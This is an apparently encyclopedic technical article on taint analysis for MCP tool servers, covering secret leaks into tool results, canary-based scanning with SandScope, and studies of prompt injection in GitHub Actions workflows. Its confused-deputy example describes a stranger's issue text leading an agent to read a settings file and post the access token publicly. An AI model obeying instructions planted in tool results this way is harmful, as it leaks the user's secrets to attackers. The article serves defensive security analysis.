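# Taint analysis of LLM agent tool results: detecting when environment, file or input data reaches the model

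## How tool output reaches a language model, and what taint analysis does

Taint analysis is a software security technique for tracking where data travels inside a program. An analyst picks some origins of data, such as a password file or a web form, and some destinations, such as a log or a database command, and checks whether anything from the origins reaches the destinations. Security engineers developed it for conventional software, such as web applications. A newer use is in language model agents, which are applications where a large language model can call other programs, known as tools. A tool may read files, query a database or call a web service, and the application usually copies the tool's output into the text that the model reads next. If the output contains a password or part of a private file, the model receives that too. Taint analysis of tool results checks for such flows.

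Models now reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) puts the number of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools over the protocol, at nearly 60,000 within 16 months.

### One tool call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It connects to tool servers, which are programs that offer tools. For each server, the host creates a client that exchanges messages with that server alone. A server may run remotely or on the user's own computer, where it exchanges messages with its client over standard input and output (stdio), the text streams that an operating system gives every process.

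A call starts with discovery, in which the client sends a `tools/list` message and the server answers with each tool's name, plain-language description and schema of accepted arguments. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model, so some text from the servers reaches the model before any tool has run.

Suppose the user now asks about the weather in New York. The model outputs a request for the tool `get_weather` with the argument "New York". The model cannot run anything itself, so the host intercepts the request and picks the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns a result. In the example in the Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page (2026), the result holds a list named `content` with one text item (72°F, partly cloudy) and a field named `isError` with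 the value false.

Then the host adds the result to the conversation. In MCP's sample code, a single line appends the result's content without checking it first. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies the format for applications built on Claude. The application sends a new message in the user role, with the tool's text inside a `tool_result` block, and the model continues its answer from there. The tool's output has its own block type, but it arrives in a message with the same role as the user's own words.

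Most failures reach the model the same way as successful results. When a tool runs and fails, for example because a web service is down or a date is in the wrong format, the server sends an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The specification advises clients to give the error text to the model, which can then correct its arguments and try again. Error messages can leak data because programmers write them for debugging and often include paths, addresses and settings that they would leave out of a normal result.

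MCP governs only the exchange between client and server, not how an application manages the model's context. A host can shorten, filter or drop a result before the model reads it, so someone monitoring a server's output sees what the host received and has to infer what the model received. Clients used to open the exchange with an `initialize` handshake, but the release that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July retired it. Each request now carries its own version and capability data. The cycle of listing tools, calling them and returning results has not changed.

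### Disclosure and instruction

Once a result is in the model's context, two separate things can go wrong.

One risk is disclosure. If a tool result contains a password, the model receives it, and so does the company that runs the model, unless the model runs locally. The host keeps the conversation history and normally resends it, password included, with each later request to the model. The model can also pass a secret from one server to another, although MCP is designed to keep servers apart. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), no server should be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" another server. But results from different servers enter the same model context, and some MCP tools rely on the model to copy text from a result into a later call. For example, a server that has to remember a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier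 as text, and the model repeats it as an argument in its next call. The model can copy an API key from a result in the same way, into the arguments of a call to a different server.

The other problem is that returned text may act as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the tool's result in one context, and nothing in the protocol forces it to treat the result purely as data. Sentences in a web page, a log or a support ticket can therefore change what the model does next, an attack known as prompt injection. Hou and colleagues cite a vulnerability, CVE-2025-53355, in a tool server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software in units named pods. The server returned the contents of pod logs, so anyone who could get a line into a log could influence a later tool call.

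The same return statement can cause disclosure, which is a failure of confidentiality, or injection, which is a failure of integrity. A check for one does not cover the other; for example, a result with no secrets may still contain a hostile instruction.

### Taint analysis on a five-line tool

A short Python tool is enough to introduce the vocabulary:

```python
def get_weather(city):
    key = os.environ["WEATHER_API_KEY"]
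    reply = requests.get(API_URL, params={"q": city, "key": key})
    if reply.ok: return reply.text
    return "Request failed: " + reply.url
```

The tool reads a key from an environment variable (a named setting that a process receives when it starts), calls a weather service and returns the answer. If the service refuses the request, the tool returns the address it tried, to help the reader diagnose the error. That address contains the key, because `requests`, the library in the third line, adds it as a parameter. A misspelt city may therefore be enough to send the key to the model.

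The environment variable here is a *source*, a place where tracked data originates. The tool's return value is a *sink*, a place where the arrival of tracked data matters. *Propagation* is the movement of data from source to sink. Here, the key goes into the variable `key`, then into the request's parameters, then into `reply.url`, and then into the string on the last line. An analyser that follows the code needs a rule for each of these steps. The step into `reply.url` is harder to handle because it happens inside the library. Without a rule for that library, the analyser loses track of the key at line 3.

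A *sanitiser* is an operation that makes tracked data safe for a particular sink. Cutting `reply.url` off at the question mark would be one, because it removes the key that follows. Some checks restrict data without making it safe. Hou and colleagues use the example of a server that fetches web pages (the case behind CVE-2025-65513), in which a schema checks that the requested address is a well-formed URL. A well-formed URL can still point to a place that the server should not contact. A sanitiser for one flow may also do nothing for another. Cutting the address protects the key but has no effect on `reply.text` in line 4, which gives the model whatever the weather service wrote. The MCP specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" but does not define what they have to remove.

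The flow of the key into the error message is *explicit* because the program copies the key's characters. In an *implicit* flow, information passes through which branch the program takes. Suppose the author shortens the last line to "Request failed". The service rejects invalid keys, so whether the program reaches line 4 or line 5 still depends partly on the key. The result therefore reveals something about whether the key is valid, even though the program copies none of the key into it. The leak is trivial in this tool, but a tool that answers yes-or-no questions about a secret's characters could reveal the whole secret over repeated calls, and searching its output for the secret's text would find nothing.

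*Static* analysis examines the source code without running it and infers that data could travel along a chain of statements. *Dynamic* analysis runs the program and observes what happens. On the weather tool, a static analyser can find the failure branch even if that branch seldom runs, whereas a dynamic test with a valid key and a real city would take line 4 and report no leak of the key. However, a static path may be impossible in practice, for instance because a check that the analyser did not understand blocks it. A dynamic finding records that a specific value did appear in a specific output field for the inputs tested. Classical dynamic trackers attach a label to each tainted value and update the labels as the program computes. A lighter method instead puts known values into the sources and searches for them in the output.

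### The model's input as the sink

Data also moves through the weather tool in the opposite direction. The value of `city` comes from the model's request, and line 3 sends it to an outside service. Much work on agent security starts with this direction. It treats the model's output as the untrusted source, since an attacker may have steered the model, and a shell, a database or the file system as the sink. Hou and colleagues call this request-side propagation. Their example is CVE-2025-53107 in `git-mcp-server`, where arguments for git operations can reach a function that executes operating-system commands. The same pattern is familiar from web applications, where the untrusted input comes from a visitor instead of a model.

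Return-side flow runs in the opposite direction. The source is a file, a secret or a downloaded page on the server's side, and the sink is the tool result, which usually becomes the model's next input. A rule for command injection can work from a list of dangerous functions, but the return-side sink is often a plain `return` statement. That statement is a sink only because the developer has registered its function as an MCP tool, or because its value reaches a function registered as one. In the page-fetching server, the request-side source is the call's arguments, while the return-side source is the body of the page the server downloaded. A generic rule that marks only client input as untrusted would miss the downloaded page.

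The Model Context Protocol specification has more concrete safeguards for tool requests than for results. It advises clients to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and to show users a tool's inputs before the call, with the stated aim of avoiding data exfiltration. It also advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model. A server may publish an output schema for this purpose, but an ordinary schema can confirm only that a field holds a string, so it would not detect an API key in that field.

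### The confused deputy

A tool can leak data through its result without being malicious. A tool written to steal secrets would hardly need the model, since it could send them directly to its author if it had network access. The more interesting threat for return-side analysis is the confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to work through the open issues of a public software repository. The agent has one tool that reads and answers issues and another that reads files in the developer's project. A stranger files an issue reporting that the build fails and asking the assistant, "for debugging", to read the deployment settings and quote the access token in its reply. When the agent calls the issue tool, the stranger's text enters the model's context as a tool result. If the model follows the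 request, it next calls the file tool to read the settings file. The file tool confirms that the path lies inside the project, as it should, and returns the contents. The token is then in the model's context, and a third call can post it as a public comment.

The stranger could not read that file, but the file tool could, and it received a valid request through the normal channel. Neither tool contains malicious code or departs from its description, so a reviewer who searches the two servers for malware will find nothing. Hou and colleagues similarly assume in their threat model that the host, client and server all come from non-malicious parties, and that the attacker controls only the inputs or the outside content that a server fetches. The attack uses two return-side flows, first of the issue text and then of the token, followed by one request-side flow when the agent posts the comment.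 Asking the user to confirm each call might stop it if the user notices the odd file path, but a developer who has already approved forty file reads that morning may not notice.

Taint analysis can show that a file's contents reach the model, but a file-reading tool is meant to return file contents. Whether the flow is a fault depends on who can trigger the call and what the file contains.

### SandScope

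SandScope is a scanner that runs tool servers and reports a *witness* when it observes recoverable data from a named source in text meant for the model. Zhuoran Tan submitted its first version, *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), on 3 January. That prototype treated the tool itself as possibly malicious and ran it only in WebAssembly, a portable program format whose runtime can keep code away from any file that the operator has not opened to it. Its case studies covered three representative tools. A June 2026 revision renamed the scanner and made the confused deputy the main threat. The Open Source Security Foundation's listing for a SandScope talk on 6 October (OpenSSF, 2026) describes the concern as attackers' inputs that cause "otherwise benign tools" to use their legitimate authority and reflect sensitive or instruction-like content into fields that the model reads. The revised scanner can also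 drive unmodified MCP servers over stdio, much as a host would, so it can scan servers that have no WebAssembly version. However, a server that runs natively has whatever access its process has, so an operator who does not trust it must supply a separate sandbox. The driver also predates the July release of MCP and opens its sessions with the `initialize` handshake, which that release retired.

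## Sources: environment variables, files and tool arguments

A witness includes the source of the data, so a scanner needs a list of possible sources before it runs anything. SandScope groups sources into environment variables, files and tool arguments, which differ mainly in who controls the data.

### Environment variables

The first class is every environment variable that a tool server's process receives, whether or not the server's code reads it. The operator of a remote server sets the values. A local server gets them from the host that launches it, so they depend on the user's configuration and the host's code. The model does not control the values in either case.

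API keys are often in the environment because the protocol directs some implementations to read them from there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines a login procedure for servers that communicate over HTTP, but tells implementations that use stdio to "retrieve credentials from the environment" instead. In Claude Desktop, the user can write the key under `env` in the configuration file `claude_desktop_config.json`, and the application passes it to the server at launch.

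According to Model Context Protocol's debugging guide, servers launched over stdio automatically inherit only a limited subset of variables, which varies by platform. In practice, the subset also depends on the software development kit (SDK), the library that the host's programmers use to implement the protocol. With the Python SDK, a server on Linux or macOS receives six variables by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Client transports*: `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`. These normally hold directory locations, an account name and terminal settings, not credentials. The SDK then adds any variables the programmer passes explicitly. The code in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* also leaves out any value that begins with `()`, because some shells have stored functions in that form and, according to a comment in the code, such functions are a security risk. The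 version 2 beta of the TypeScript SDK, described in Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, similarly falls back on a list of variables "deemed safe to inherit" when the programmer specifies no environment.

Unlike the Python and TypeScript SDKs, version 1 of the C# SDK lets a server inherit every environment variable of the host's process unless the programmer turns inheritance off, according to Model Context Protocol's *Transports*. The page warns that credentials such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `OPENAI_API_KEY` then flow into third-party servers. It offers a restricted list, aligned with the Python and TypeScript defaults, but notes that some servers will fail to start or misbehave without variables the list omits, such as proxy settings.

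The debugging guide's general statement is therefore wrong for a host that uses the C# defaults. The same weather server could run with a single API key under one host and with all of a developer's cloud credentials under another. A scanner launches the server itself, so its findings apply to the environment it supplied. To know their own exposure, users also have to check which environment variables their host passes to the server.

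### Files

The second class is the contents of files that the server process can open. Unless WebAssembly or another sandbox restricts the server, it can open every file that its user account can. These include files that the tool has no reason to return, such as private keys, caches and browser data.

Whoever last wrote to a file controls its contents, and one project folder can have many writers. The folder may hold the user's own notes, a README from a stranger, packages written by hundreds of programmers, and a log that any website visitor can add a line to.

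A file-reading tool that can open `claude_desktop_config.json`, the host's configuration file, can return the API keys of every server configured there. Restricting which environment variables servers inherit keeps one server's key out of another's environment, but it does not protect the file where the user wrote the key.

SandScope limits how much file data it treats as a source. The January prototype capped file contents at 64 KB. It cut long sources into snippets and searched the output for each one, so without a cap, a large file would slow the search and make accidental matches more likely. The cap can also make the scanner miss data. If a tool returns line 5,000 of a long log, the scanner may have no copy of that line to compare with the output.

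### Tool arguments

The third class consists of the values in the `arguments` field of a `tools/call` message. The model normally writes these values. Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own, based on its context and the user's prompts. The user influences the arguments through the request, and an attacker can influence them through any text that has entered the context. During a scan, a test generator writes the arguments instead. SandScope's generator reads each tool's published input schema and produces minimal arguments that fit it, while avoiding destructive operations.

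When a tool repeats an argument that the model wrote, it discloses nothing new to the model, though the echo may be a fault for other reasons, depending on the tool and the caller. Some input, however, comes from the user. In the July 2026 release of MCP, a server can answer a call by asking for more information, such as the user's GitHub username. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer in a separate field, `inputResponses`. The user can type that answer into a form without the model seeing it, so a tool that copies it into its result may disclose it to the model. SandScope is likely to miss such flows because it explores tools with simple calls and can overlook behaviour that needs several turns of interaction.

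### Secrecy and authorship

For a value from any of the three classes, the question of confidentiality is whether it is secret, and the question of integrity is whether an attacker could have written it. The answers are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | An attacker could not have written it | An attacker could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | An API key in the host's configuration | A search query that contains private details, which the model wrote after reading a stranger's web page |
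| **Not secret** | A debug setting with the value `true` | The README of a public repository that accepts outside contributions |

The only risk with an API key that only the user can set is that leaking it would give others access to a paid service. An attacker can't use it to pass instructions to the model. Returning a public README leaks nothing, but a contributor may have added a paragraph addressed to AI assistants.

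The search query is harder to place because its position depends on what is in the model's context. If a user asks for the weather in New York and the model searches for "weather New York", the query belongs with the debug setting. Once the context contains both private material and hostile text, the query moves to the top right, because an attacker can use the hostile text to instruct the model to put the private material into the query. Arguments can also contain secrets in legitimate use. The MCP specification advises server developers not to copy parameters that hold passwords, tokens or personal data into HTTP headers, where network intermediaries can read them.

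The type of source does not determine whether a value is secret or attacker-controlled. The README of a private repository may be secret because it names internal servers. An environment variable can contain an attacker's text, since automated build systems often store the branch name of a proposed code change in one, and the person proposing the change picks that name. SandScope records only that a value came from the environment or from a file, so the person who reads the finding has to work out whether the value is secret or attacker-controlled. Static analysers need their own rules for recognising sensitive or external data.

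The distinction also affects the fix. A developer can remove an API key from an error message without losing anything, but removing the README from the result of a tool that reads READMEs would defeat the tool's purpose. That tool needs a different protection, such as limits on what the agent may do after reading outside text.

### Planting canaries

SandScope plants canaries, which are unique, harmless values, instead of using real secrets. It puts different canaries in the environment, the files and the arguments. Real secrets make poor test data because the tester may not know every secret on the machine, the same secret may be in several places, and a report that quotes one is another leak.

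Suppose a tester of the weather tool from the previous section sets `WEATHER_API_KEY` to `ENVq7x2Kd90vT`, puts `FILm4Zp81LwYc` in a file that the server can read, and asks for the weather in a city called `ARGt6Hn35RbJs`. The weather service rejects the invented key, and the tool returns an error message that includes the address it tried. The message contains the key and the city name but not the string from the file. The tester can conclude that the key and the city name reached the result, and that this run gave no evidence that the file's contents did.

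If the tester had used one value in all three places, a harmless echo of the city would have looked exactly like a leaked key or the contents of the file. It also helps to give each variable and each file its own canary, so that a match identifies which one leaked. Using new canaries for every run helps with servers that store data between calls, because an old canary in a new result then points to the stored copy. Letters and digits are the safest characters for canaries, since web addresses and JSON strings may encode other characters, changing the text that a scanner has to find.

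Canaries also change what the program does. Here the invented key made the service refuse the request, which exposed a leak that a valid key would have hidden. More often, canaries make the tester miss leaks. A server that logs in before doing anything else will stop at the login and never run its later code. SandScope can miss flows that require authentication, realistic user data or a complex workspace. Canaries can also fail as tool arguments, because a parameter that must be a date or a number will not accept a random string.

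Data that wasn't planted is harder to trace to its source. In SandScope's June study, one server's output contained configuration text, but no byte-level match tied it to a planted source. The text may well have come from a file, but the run did not confirm this.

### Why a network request is not a source

Network intents are not a fourth class of source, although tools also read from the network. SandScope records what its papers call a network intent when a tool's output indicates an attempt to fetch an address. This record does not supply data that the scanner could look for afterwards.

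The January prototype identified an intended request from the tool's output but did not fetch the response, so the only text it could search for was the request's address. Since the address came from that output, searching the output for it would always succeed and prove nothing. A useful search would have needed the text of the response.

The terminology has not settled. The January version counted fetch intents as sources. The June revision lists environment, file and tool-input sources in its summary and records network activity separately, but its conclusion still refers to "network-intent" sources. Recording network activity separately is better because a reader who sees a source in a finding will assume that the scanner matched data from that source.

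An intent is still useful because it records what the tool tried to do. A calculator that tries to contact an outside server is worth investigating even if its result is a plain number. If the address contains an environment canary, the tool was about to send that value to an outside party. This request-side leak may never appear in the text the model reads.

### Four difficult cases

Searching tool results for the value of an environment variable such as `DEBUG=true` is useless, because so short a value appears by chance in unrelated results. The tester cannot replace it with a canary either, because the server accepts only two values. But the variable controls which code runs, and with `DEBUG` on, error messages may include file paths and internal values. It therefore works better as a test condition than as tracked data, and a tester can run the server once with it on and once with it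 off.

A secret may also sit in a file whose path is a tool argument, as in the earlier example of the stranger who asked an agent to read the deployment settings. The source of the token is the file, because the argument only selected which file the tool opened and did not contain the token. When a tainted value determines where a program reads data, classical taint trackers can either treat that data as tainted or not. A scanner that matches text does not link the data to the argument, so its report should keep the call's arguments next to the match. Without them, a reader can't tell that an outsider could choose which secret leaked. The test also needs a real path to a file containing a canary, because a random string in the path argument will usually produce only a "file not found" message.

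The same secret often exists in both a file and the environment. Many programs read a settings file named `.env` when they start and copy its values into their own environment. If the real key then appears in a result, a tester cannot tell from the text alone which copy the tool used. Planting a different canary in each place can settle that, but the scanner labels a match by where the tester planted the value, not the last place it passed through. If the program loads the file's canary into its environment and then prints it, the scanner will report a file source. The reverse can happen on Linux, where a process can read its own starting environment through the special file `/proc/self/environ`. If a file-reading tool returns this file, the scanner will report an environment source. Both labels are correct under the definition, but a developer who repairs only the labelled source may leave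 the other route open.

A web page that a tool fetches is outside data, and Hou and colleagues treat its body as a return-side source. The body falls into none of SandScope's three classes. The address is an argument and the attempt to fetch it is a network intent, but the scanner has no known text to match against the page's contents. A tester can supply that text by publishing a page that contains a canary and passing the page's address to the tool. The address must be public because a well-written server will refuse to fetch from the local machine or a private network.

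## Sinks: the tool results, prompts and messages a model reads

A scanner has to look for a planted value in the model-visible content, which is everything the host places in the model's context: tool results, the application's own prompt and the earlier messages of the conversation. The sink is the single request in which the host sends all of this to the model, usually as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Someone who tests a tool server without a host never sees this request, so they have to search text from an earlier stage and judge how likely it is to reach the model.

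### Three places to look

The earliest place to search is the tool's output, meaning everything its process writes to output streams and log files. The next is the response returned through the protocol, which for an MCP tool is the result of a `tools/call` request. The last is the request the host sends to the model.

Searching everything the tool emits produces false alarms. Suppose the weather tool writes the full address, including the key, to a log and returns only "Request failed". The search would flag the key even though the model does not receive it. It can also miss text that the model receives but the tool did not write, such as a file the host fetches from a link the tool returned.

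Searching only the protocol result excludes the log, but the host still controls what it forwards to the model. If a host keeps only the first 10,000 characters of a result, it may cut off the key, and the scanner then reports a flow that does not happen in that host. The scanner can also miss text that never passes through the protocol. If the application pastes a settings file into its system prompt, the model reads the file on every turn even if every tool result is clean.

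Recording the model request avoids both errors, but only for the host under test, because another host or the next version of the same one may shorten results differently. The analyst also has to modify or intercept the host to obtain the request. For the author of a tool server used with many hosts, the protocol result is the better sink, because any host could forward any part of it. For a company that runs a single agent, recording the requests is better.

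SandScope's January prototype, described in *MCP-SandboxScan*, searched standard output for sinks, defined as any text that represented a prompt, a list of messages or a result field that an agent might include in a later prompt. The June revision also extracts sinks from recorded MCP exchanges, which is how it tests real servers. SandScope labels text as visible to the model if a host would normally forward text from that position, but it does not intercept the host's calls to the model.

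### SandScope's extraction rules

The January prototype read standard output one line at a time. Suppose a debugging version of the weather tool prints these four lines, with the canaries from the previous section:

```
PROMPT: Describe the weather in ARGt6Hn35RbJs
{"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Use key ENVq7x2Kd90vT"}], "trace": "ENVq7x2Kd90vT"}
{"status": "401 for key ENVq7x2Kd90vT", "id": "r-81", "report": {"city": "ARGt6Hn35RbJs", "unit": "F", "temp": 72, "links": ["/v1?key=ENVq7x2Kd90vT"]}}
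Request failed: /v1?key=ENVq7x2Kd90vT
```

The first line contains the marker `PROMPT:`, so SandScope records the whole line as a sink. This rule catches tools that print prompt text for debugging or for another program to read.

The second line is valid JSON with a `messages` field, a format many model services accept for conversations. SandScope takes the `content` string of each message and joins the strings with line breaks. It also records a `prompt` field if its value is a string. Although the `trace` field contains the key, SandScope does not record that field here, because it collects other fields only from JSON lines that have neither `prompt` nor `messages`.

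The third line has neither, so SandScope collects its string leaves, which are the strings at the ends of the JSON structure's branches. It stores each one with its JSONPath, a notation for a position in a JSON document. In `$.report.links[0]`, the `$` stands for the whole document and `[0]` for the first item of a list. SandScope then filters out very short strings and fields that look like metadata, such as statuses and identifiers. Assuming a minimum length of a few characters, the third line gives:

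| JSONPath | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `$.status` | `401 for key ENVq7x2Kd90vT` | Discarded as a status field |
| `$.id` | `r-81` | Discarded as an identifier |
| `$.report.city` | `ARGt6Hn35RbJs` | Kept |
| `$.report.unit` | `F` | Discarded as too short |
| `$.report.temp` | `72` | Not collected, because it is a number |
| `$.report.links[0]` | `/v1?key=ENVq7x2Kd90vT` | Kept |

Most status and identifier fields hold values such as `ok` or a request number, so searching them would mainly add accidental matches. But the status in this example contains the key, and the scanner finds the leak only because the tool repeats the key in a link. Identifiers can also be sensitive. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that if a server has no login, anyone with an identifier, such as the earlier shopping basket's, can use what it refers to.

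SandScope ignores the fourth line because it is neither JSON nor marked as a prompt. An agent that pastes standard output directly into its context would give the model that line, including the key. This gap matters less for MCP servers because the protocol puts even plain text inside a JSON message, where the error would appear at `$.result.content[0].text`.

Reading line by line can also miss sinks. If a tool spreads one JSON object over several lines for readability, most of the lines are not valid JSON by themselves, so the rules skip them. A tool that returns chat history may also use a `messages` field but store each message under `text` instead of `content`. The January rules would find no sink in that line.

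In one of the January case studies, a tool printed a hostile instruction from its own code inside a `messages` field. SandScope extracted the instruction as a sink but reported no flow, because the text matched no environment variable or file. A model could still have obeyed the instruction. In another, a tool tried to open files outside its sandbox and printed only plain error messages when the sandbox blocked it. SandScope kept those messages as evidence of the attempt but counted no sinks.

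### Which MCP fields reach the model

The MCP specification allows a tool result's `content` list to hold text, images, audio, embedded resources and resource links. An embedded resource includes a file's text in a nested field, which a scanner that reads only top-level text items would miss. A resource link contains an address, a name and a description, and the client can fetch the file later. A search of the first result would then find the file's path but not its contents. Images arrive as encoded data, so a text search cannot find an API key in a screenshot, although a model that accepts images can read it.

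Servers can attach annotations to each item, including an intended audience. The Model Context Protocol's Python SDK reference describes annotations as optional information that a client can use, so an item marked `"audience": ["user"]` may still reach the model. Scanners should still search such items, and servers should not rely on the marking to protect secrets.

The `structuredContent` field holds machine-readable data. The specification recommends that servers also send this data as JSON in a text item for older clients, so a leaked value often appears in both places. A leak count should include that value once but record both positions, because a host may forward only one of them to the model. The two copies can also differ. In one of the specification's examples, the text gives two users' names and email addresses, while the structured data also includes their identifiers.

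Developers disagree on whether the model reads structured content. HexDocs' *MCP Server Data Structures Documentation*, for an Elixir library, describes an extended result type in which `content` goes into the model's context and structured content goes to the user interface instead. Datalayer's *Results*, which documents a tool server for Jupyter notebooks, warns that most clients have not adopted the structured field, so a result with no text is invisible to them. But the MCP specification lists helping language models parse returned data as a benefit of output schemas, which only makes sense if some hosts show models the structured data. A server developer cannot know which host will run the server and should assume that the model sees both fields.

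The July 2026 release also allows `structuredContent` to be any JSON value, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). Earlier, it had to be an object with named fields. The protocol's proposal for the change includes a bare string, whose JSONPath is `$`, among the permitted values. A scanner that expects named fields and loops over them will find none in a bare string, so it will miss a secret that makes up the whole value.

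A tool that runs and fails returns an ordinary error result. If the request names an unknown tool, has the wrong structure or causes a server error, the server instead sends a protocol error, which clients may pass to the model but don't have to. Scanners should search both kinds of error but label them differently, since error results are much more likely to reach the model.

The June SandScope study observed a real server returning an argument of a failed call in its result. SandScope called a code-repository tool with a made-up repository or query value that contained a canary. The server tried the operation, failed because the value was invalid or inaccessible, and repeated the value in text that a host would forward to the model. The echo disclosed nothing new to the caller, which had supplied the value.

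The `_meta` field carries extra data, such as a timestamp or the name of the service that supplied an answer. A host may use this data internally without showing it to the model, so a match in `_meta` is weaker evidence that the model read the data than a match in a text item.

The model also sees tool descriptions, because the host normally gives it the list of tools. Most descriptions are fixed text, but a server can build one from its configuration when it starts. If a description read "Queries the database at" followed by a connection address containing a password, it would expose the password before the first tool call. The June study lists tool results, prompt and message fields, and structured return data as SandScope's sinks, but not tool descriptions, which SandScope uses to classify what tools can do. A tester checking descriptions for secrets should therefore also search the `tools/list`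 response.

### Exceptions, output streams and logs

Exceptions can carry data that the tool's code never references. Suppose the author of the weather tool replaces its last two lines with `reply.raise_for_status()` followed by `return reply.text`. The code no longer refers to `reply.url`, but when the service rejects a request, the `requests` library raises an exception whose message includes the full address and therefore the key. The tool's code alone doesn't show whether the model receives the key, because the framework around the tool may put the message into an error result, send a protocol error or replace the message with a general one.

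In a tool server that runs over stdio, standard output carries protocol messages, so a stray `print` does not create a tool result and may cause an error in the client. But many tools run another program, such as a compiler or a test suite, and return its standard output, often together with its standard error, as part of the result. A build script that prints its environment variables for debugging would then send them all to the model, even if the script was written years before anyone connected it to one.

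SandScope's January prototype captured both standard output and standard error, and its threat model assumed that the agent interprets both, but it extracted sinks only from standard output. It searched standard error for signs of network requests and blocked file access. If a tool printed a secret only to standard error, the prototype would therefore detect no flow, even if the agent read that stream.

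MCP servers can also send log messages to the client. The Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of the July release candidate with the previous specification lists this feature as proposed for deprecation, to be replaced by standard error or OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting diagnostic data. The Python SDK's reference confirms the deprecation. While the feature remains, a server may send log messages only for requests in which the client has set a log level. Moving logs out of the protocol makes a host less likely to forward them by accident, but it also removes them from the record that a protocol-level scanner searches.

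Data written to a log can still reach the model later. If the weather server writes its key to a log file and a developer later asks an agent why the server keeps failing, the agent may open that file with a different tool. The logging call and the tool call may each look harmless when examined separately. A tester can search logs and standard error for canaries, report any matches separately from those in tool results, and then check whether any of the agent's tools can read the logged output wherever it is stored.

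### Prompts that the program writes itself

Some data reaches the model without any tool returning it. An agent program usually builds its prompt by inserting a user's question, a customer's ticket or a document into a template, and a tool server can do this too. The same comparison of releases shows a proposed deprecation of sampling, which lets a server run the model through the client, and recommends that servers call model services directly. The prompts for these direct calls never pass through the MCP client, so a scanner that reads MCP messages can detect at most what the server does with the answer.

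The simplest check looks for the line of code that fills the template. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe a static analyser that flags code such as this:

```python
system_prompt = f"You are a support agent. Ticket: {ticket}"
```

The `f` before the string tells Python to insert the value of `ticket`. Agent Audit detects user input that enters a system prompt this way, as well as input added with Python's `.format()` method, by joining strings, or by appending with `+=`. It merges the alerts if its general prompt rule and its rule for LangChain, a widely used agent framework, flag the same line.

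The concern here is injection, because the system prompt also holds the developer's instructions. Moving the ticket into a separate user message would keep it apart from those instructions, but the model would still read it. The prompt rule therefore checks where user input goes, not whether a secret reaches the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on their own benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, where it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. Agent Audit's scores combine results from 57 rules, many of which concern dangerous function calls, exposed credentials or MCP settings, so they do not measure how well the prompt rules perform. Its taint analysis also stays within a single function, so it cannot follow the ticket from a function that receives it to another that builds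 the prompt.

### TaintAWI: following GitHub data into a prompt

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, is a good place to study assembled prompts because the code that assembles them is often public. A repository can contain workflows, which are files that list steps to run when something happens, such as a stranger opening an issue. Steps can call reusable components named actions, and some actions run an AI agent. A shortened version of a workflow from OpenAI's `codex` repository looks like this:

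```yaml
uses: openai/codex-action@v1
with:
  allow-users: "*"
  prompt: |
    Choose labels for this issue.
    Issue body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
```

GitHub replaces the expression on the last line with the issue's text before the action starts, so the model receives the stranger's text and the maintainer's instructions as one prompt.

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built TaintAWI to find such flows without running the workflows. They first had to identify which inputs are prompts, since each action names its inputs differently. They used a language model to extract prompt inputs, outputs and access controls from the published interfaces of 1,033 AI-related actions. Two authors checked a random sample of 100 and agreed with 95.9% of the fields, and the team reviewed the most widely used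 actions by hand. They found prompt inputs in 453 actions, but only 21 had explicit controls on who could run them.

TaintAWI then converts each workflow into a graph whose edges show where data can move, for example from an event field to an action's input, or from one step's output to a later script. It marks fields that an outsider can write, such as issue text, comments and branch names, and follows the edges from them. If marked data reaches the prompt of an action whose agent can use tools, the path is what Wang and colleagues call a prompt-to-agent flow.

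If an action only returns text, marked data in its prompt is not enough for TaintAWI to report a flow. TaintAWI treats everything the model returns as influenced by the outsider and traces it through the rest of the workflow. If the output reaches a command that changes something, such as `gh issue edit`, TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-script flow. The `codex` workflow contains both kinds of flow, because an agent reads the issue and a later step applies the labels the agent chooses.

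Before reporting either kind, TaintAWI checks whether an outsider can trigger it. TaintAWI treats the flow as blocked if a condition limits the workflow to maintainers, but not if the workflow sets `allow-users: "*"`, which admits everyone. It also doesn't count a prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions as protection, because the model reads that prompt alongside the hostile text.

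Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found qualifying flows in 881 workflows, and guards blocked the flows in 362 of these. They reviewed the remaining 519 workflows by hand and judged 496 exploitable under their threat model, a precision of 95.6%. Of the 496, 103 were prompt-to-agent cases and 419 were prompt-to-script cases, with 26 in both groups. They counted 343 as previously unknown. Maintainers had sent 26 responses, and in 24 cases they accepted or fixed the problem.

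The split between the two groups understates the prompt's importance as a sink. A prompt-to-script flow also passes through the prompt, so outside text reached a model in all 496 cases. TaintAWI reports most of them at a later command because the action involved had no tools of its own. An analyst interested only in what the model reads would count all 496 at the prompt, plus the flows that TaintAWI omits because the model's answer changes nothing.

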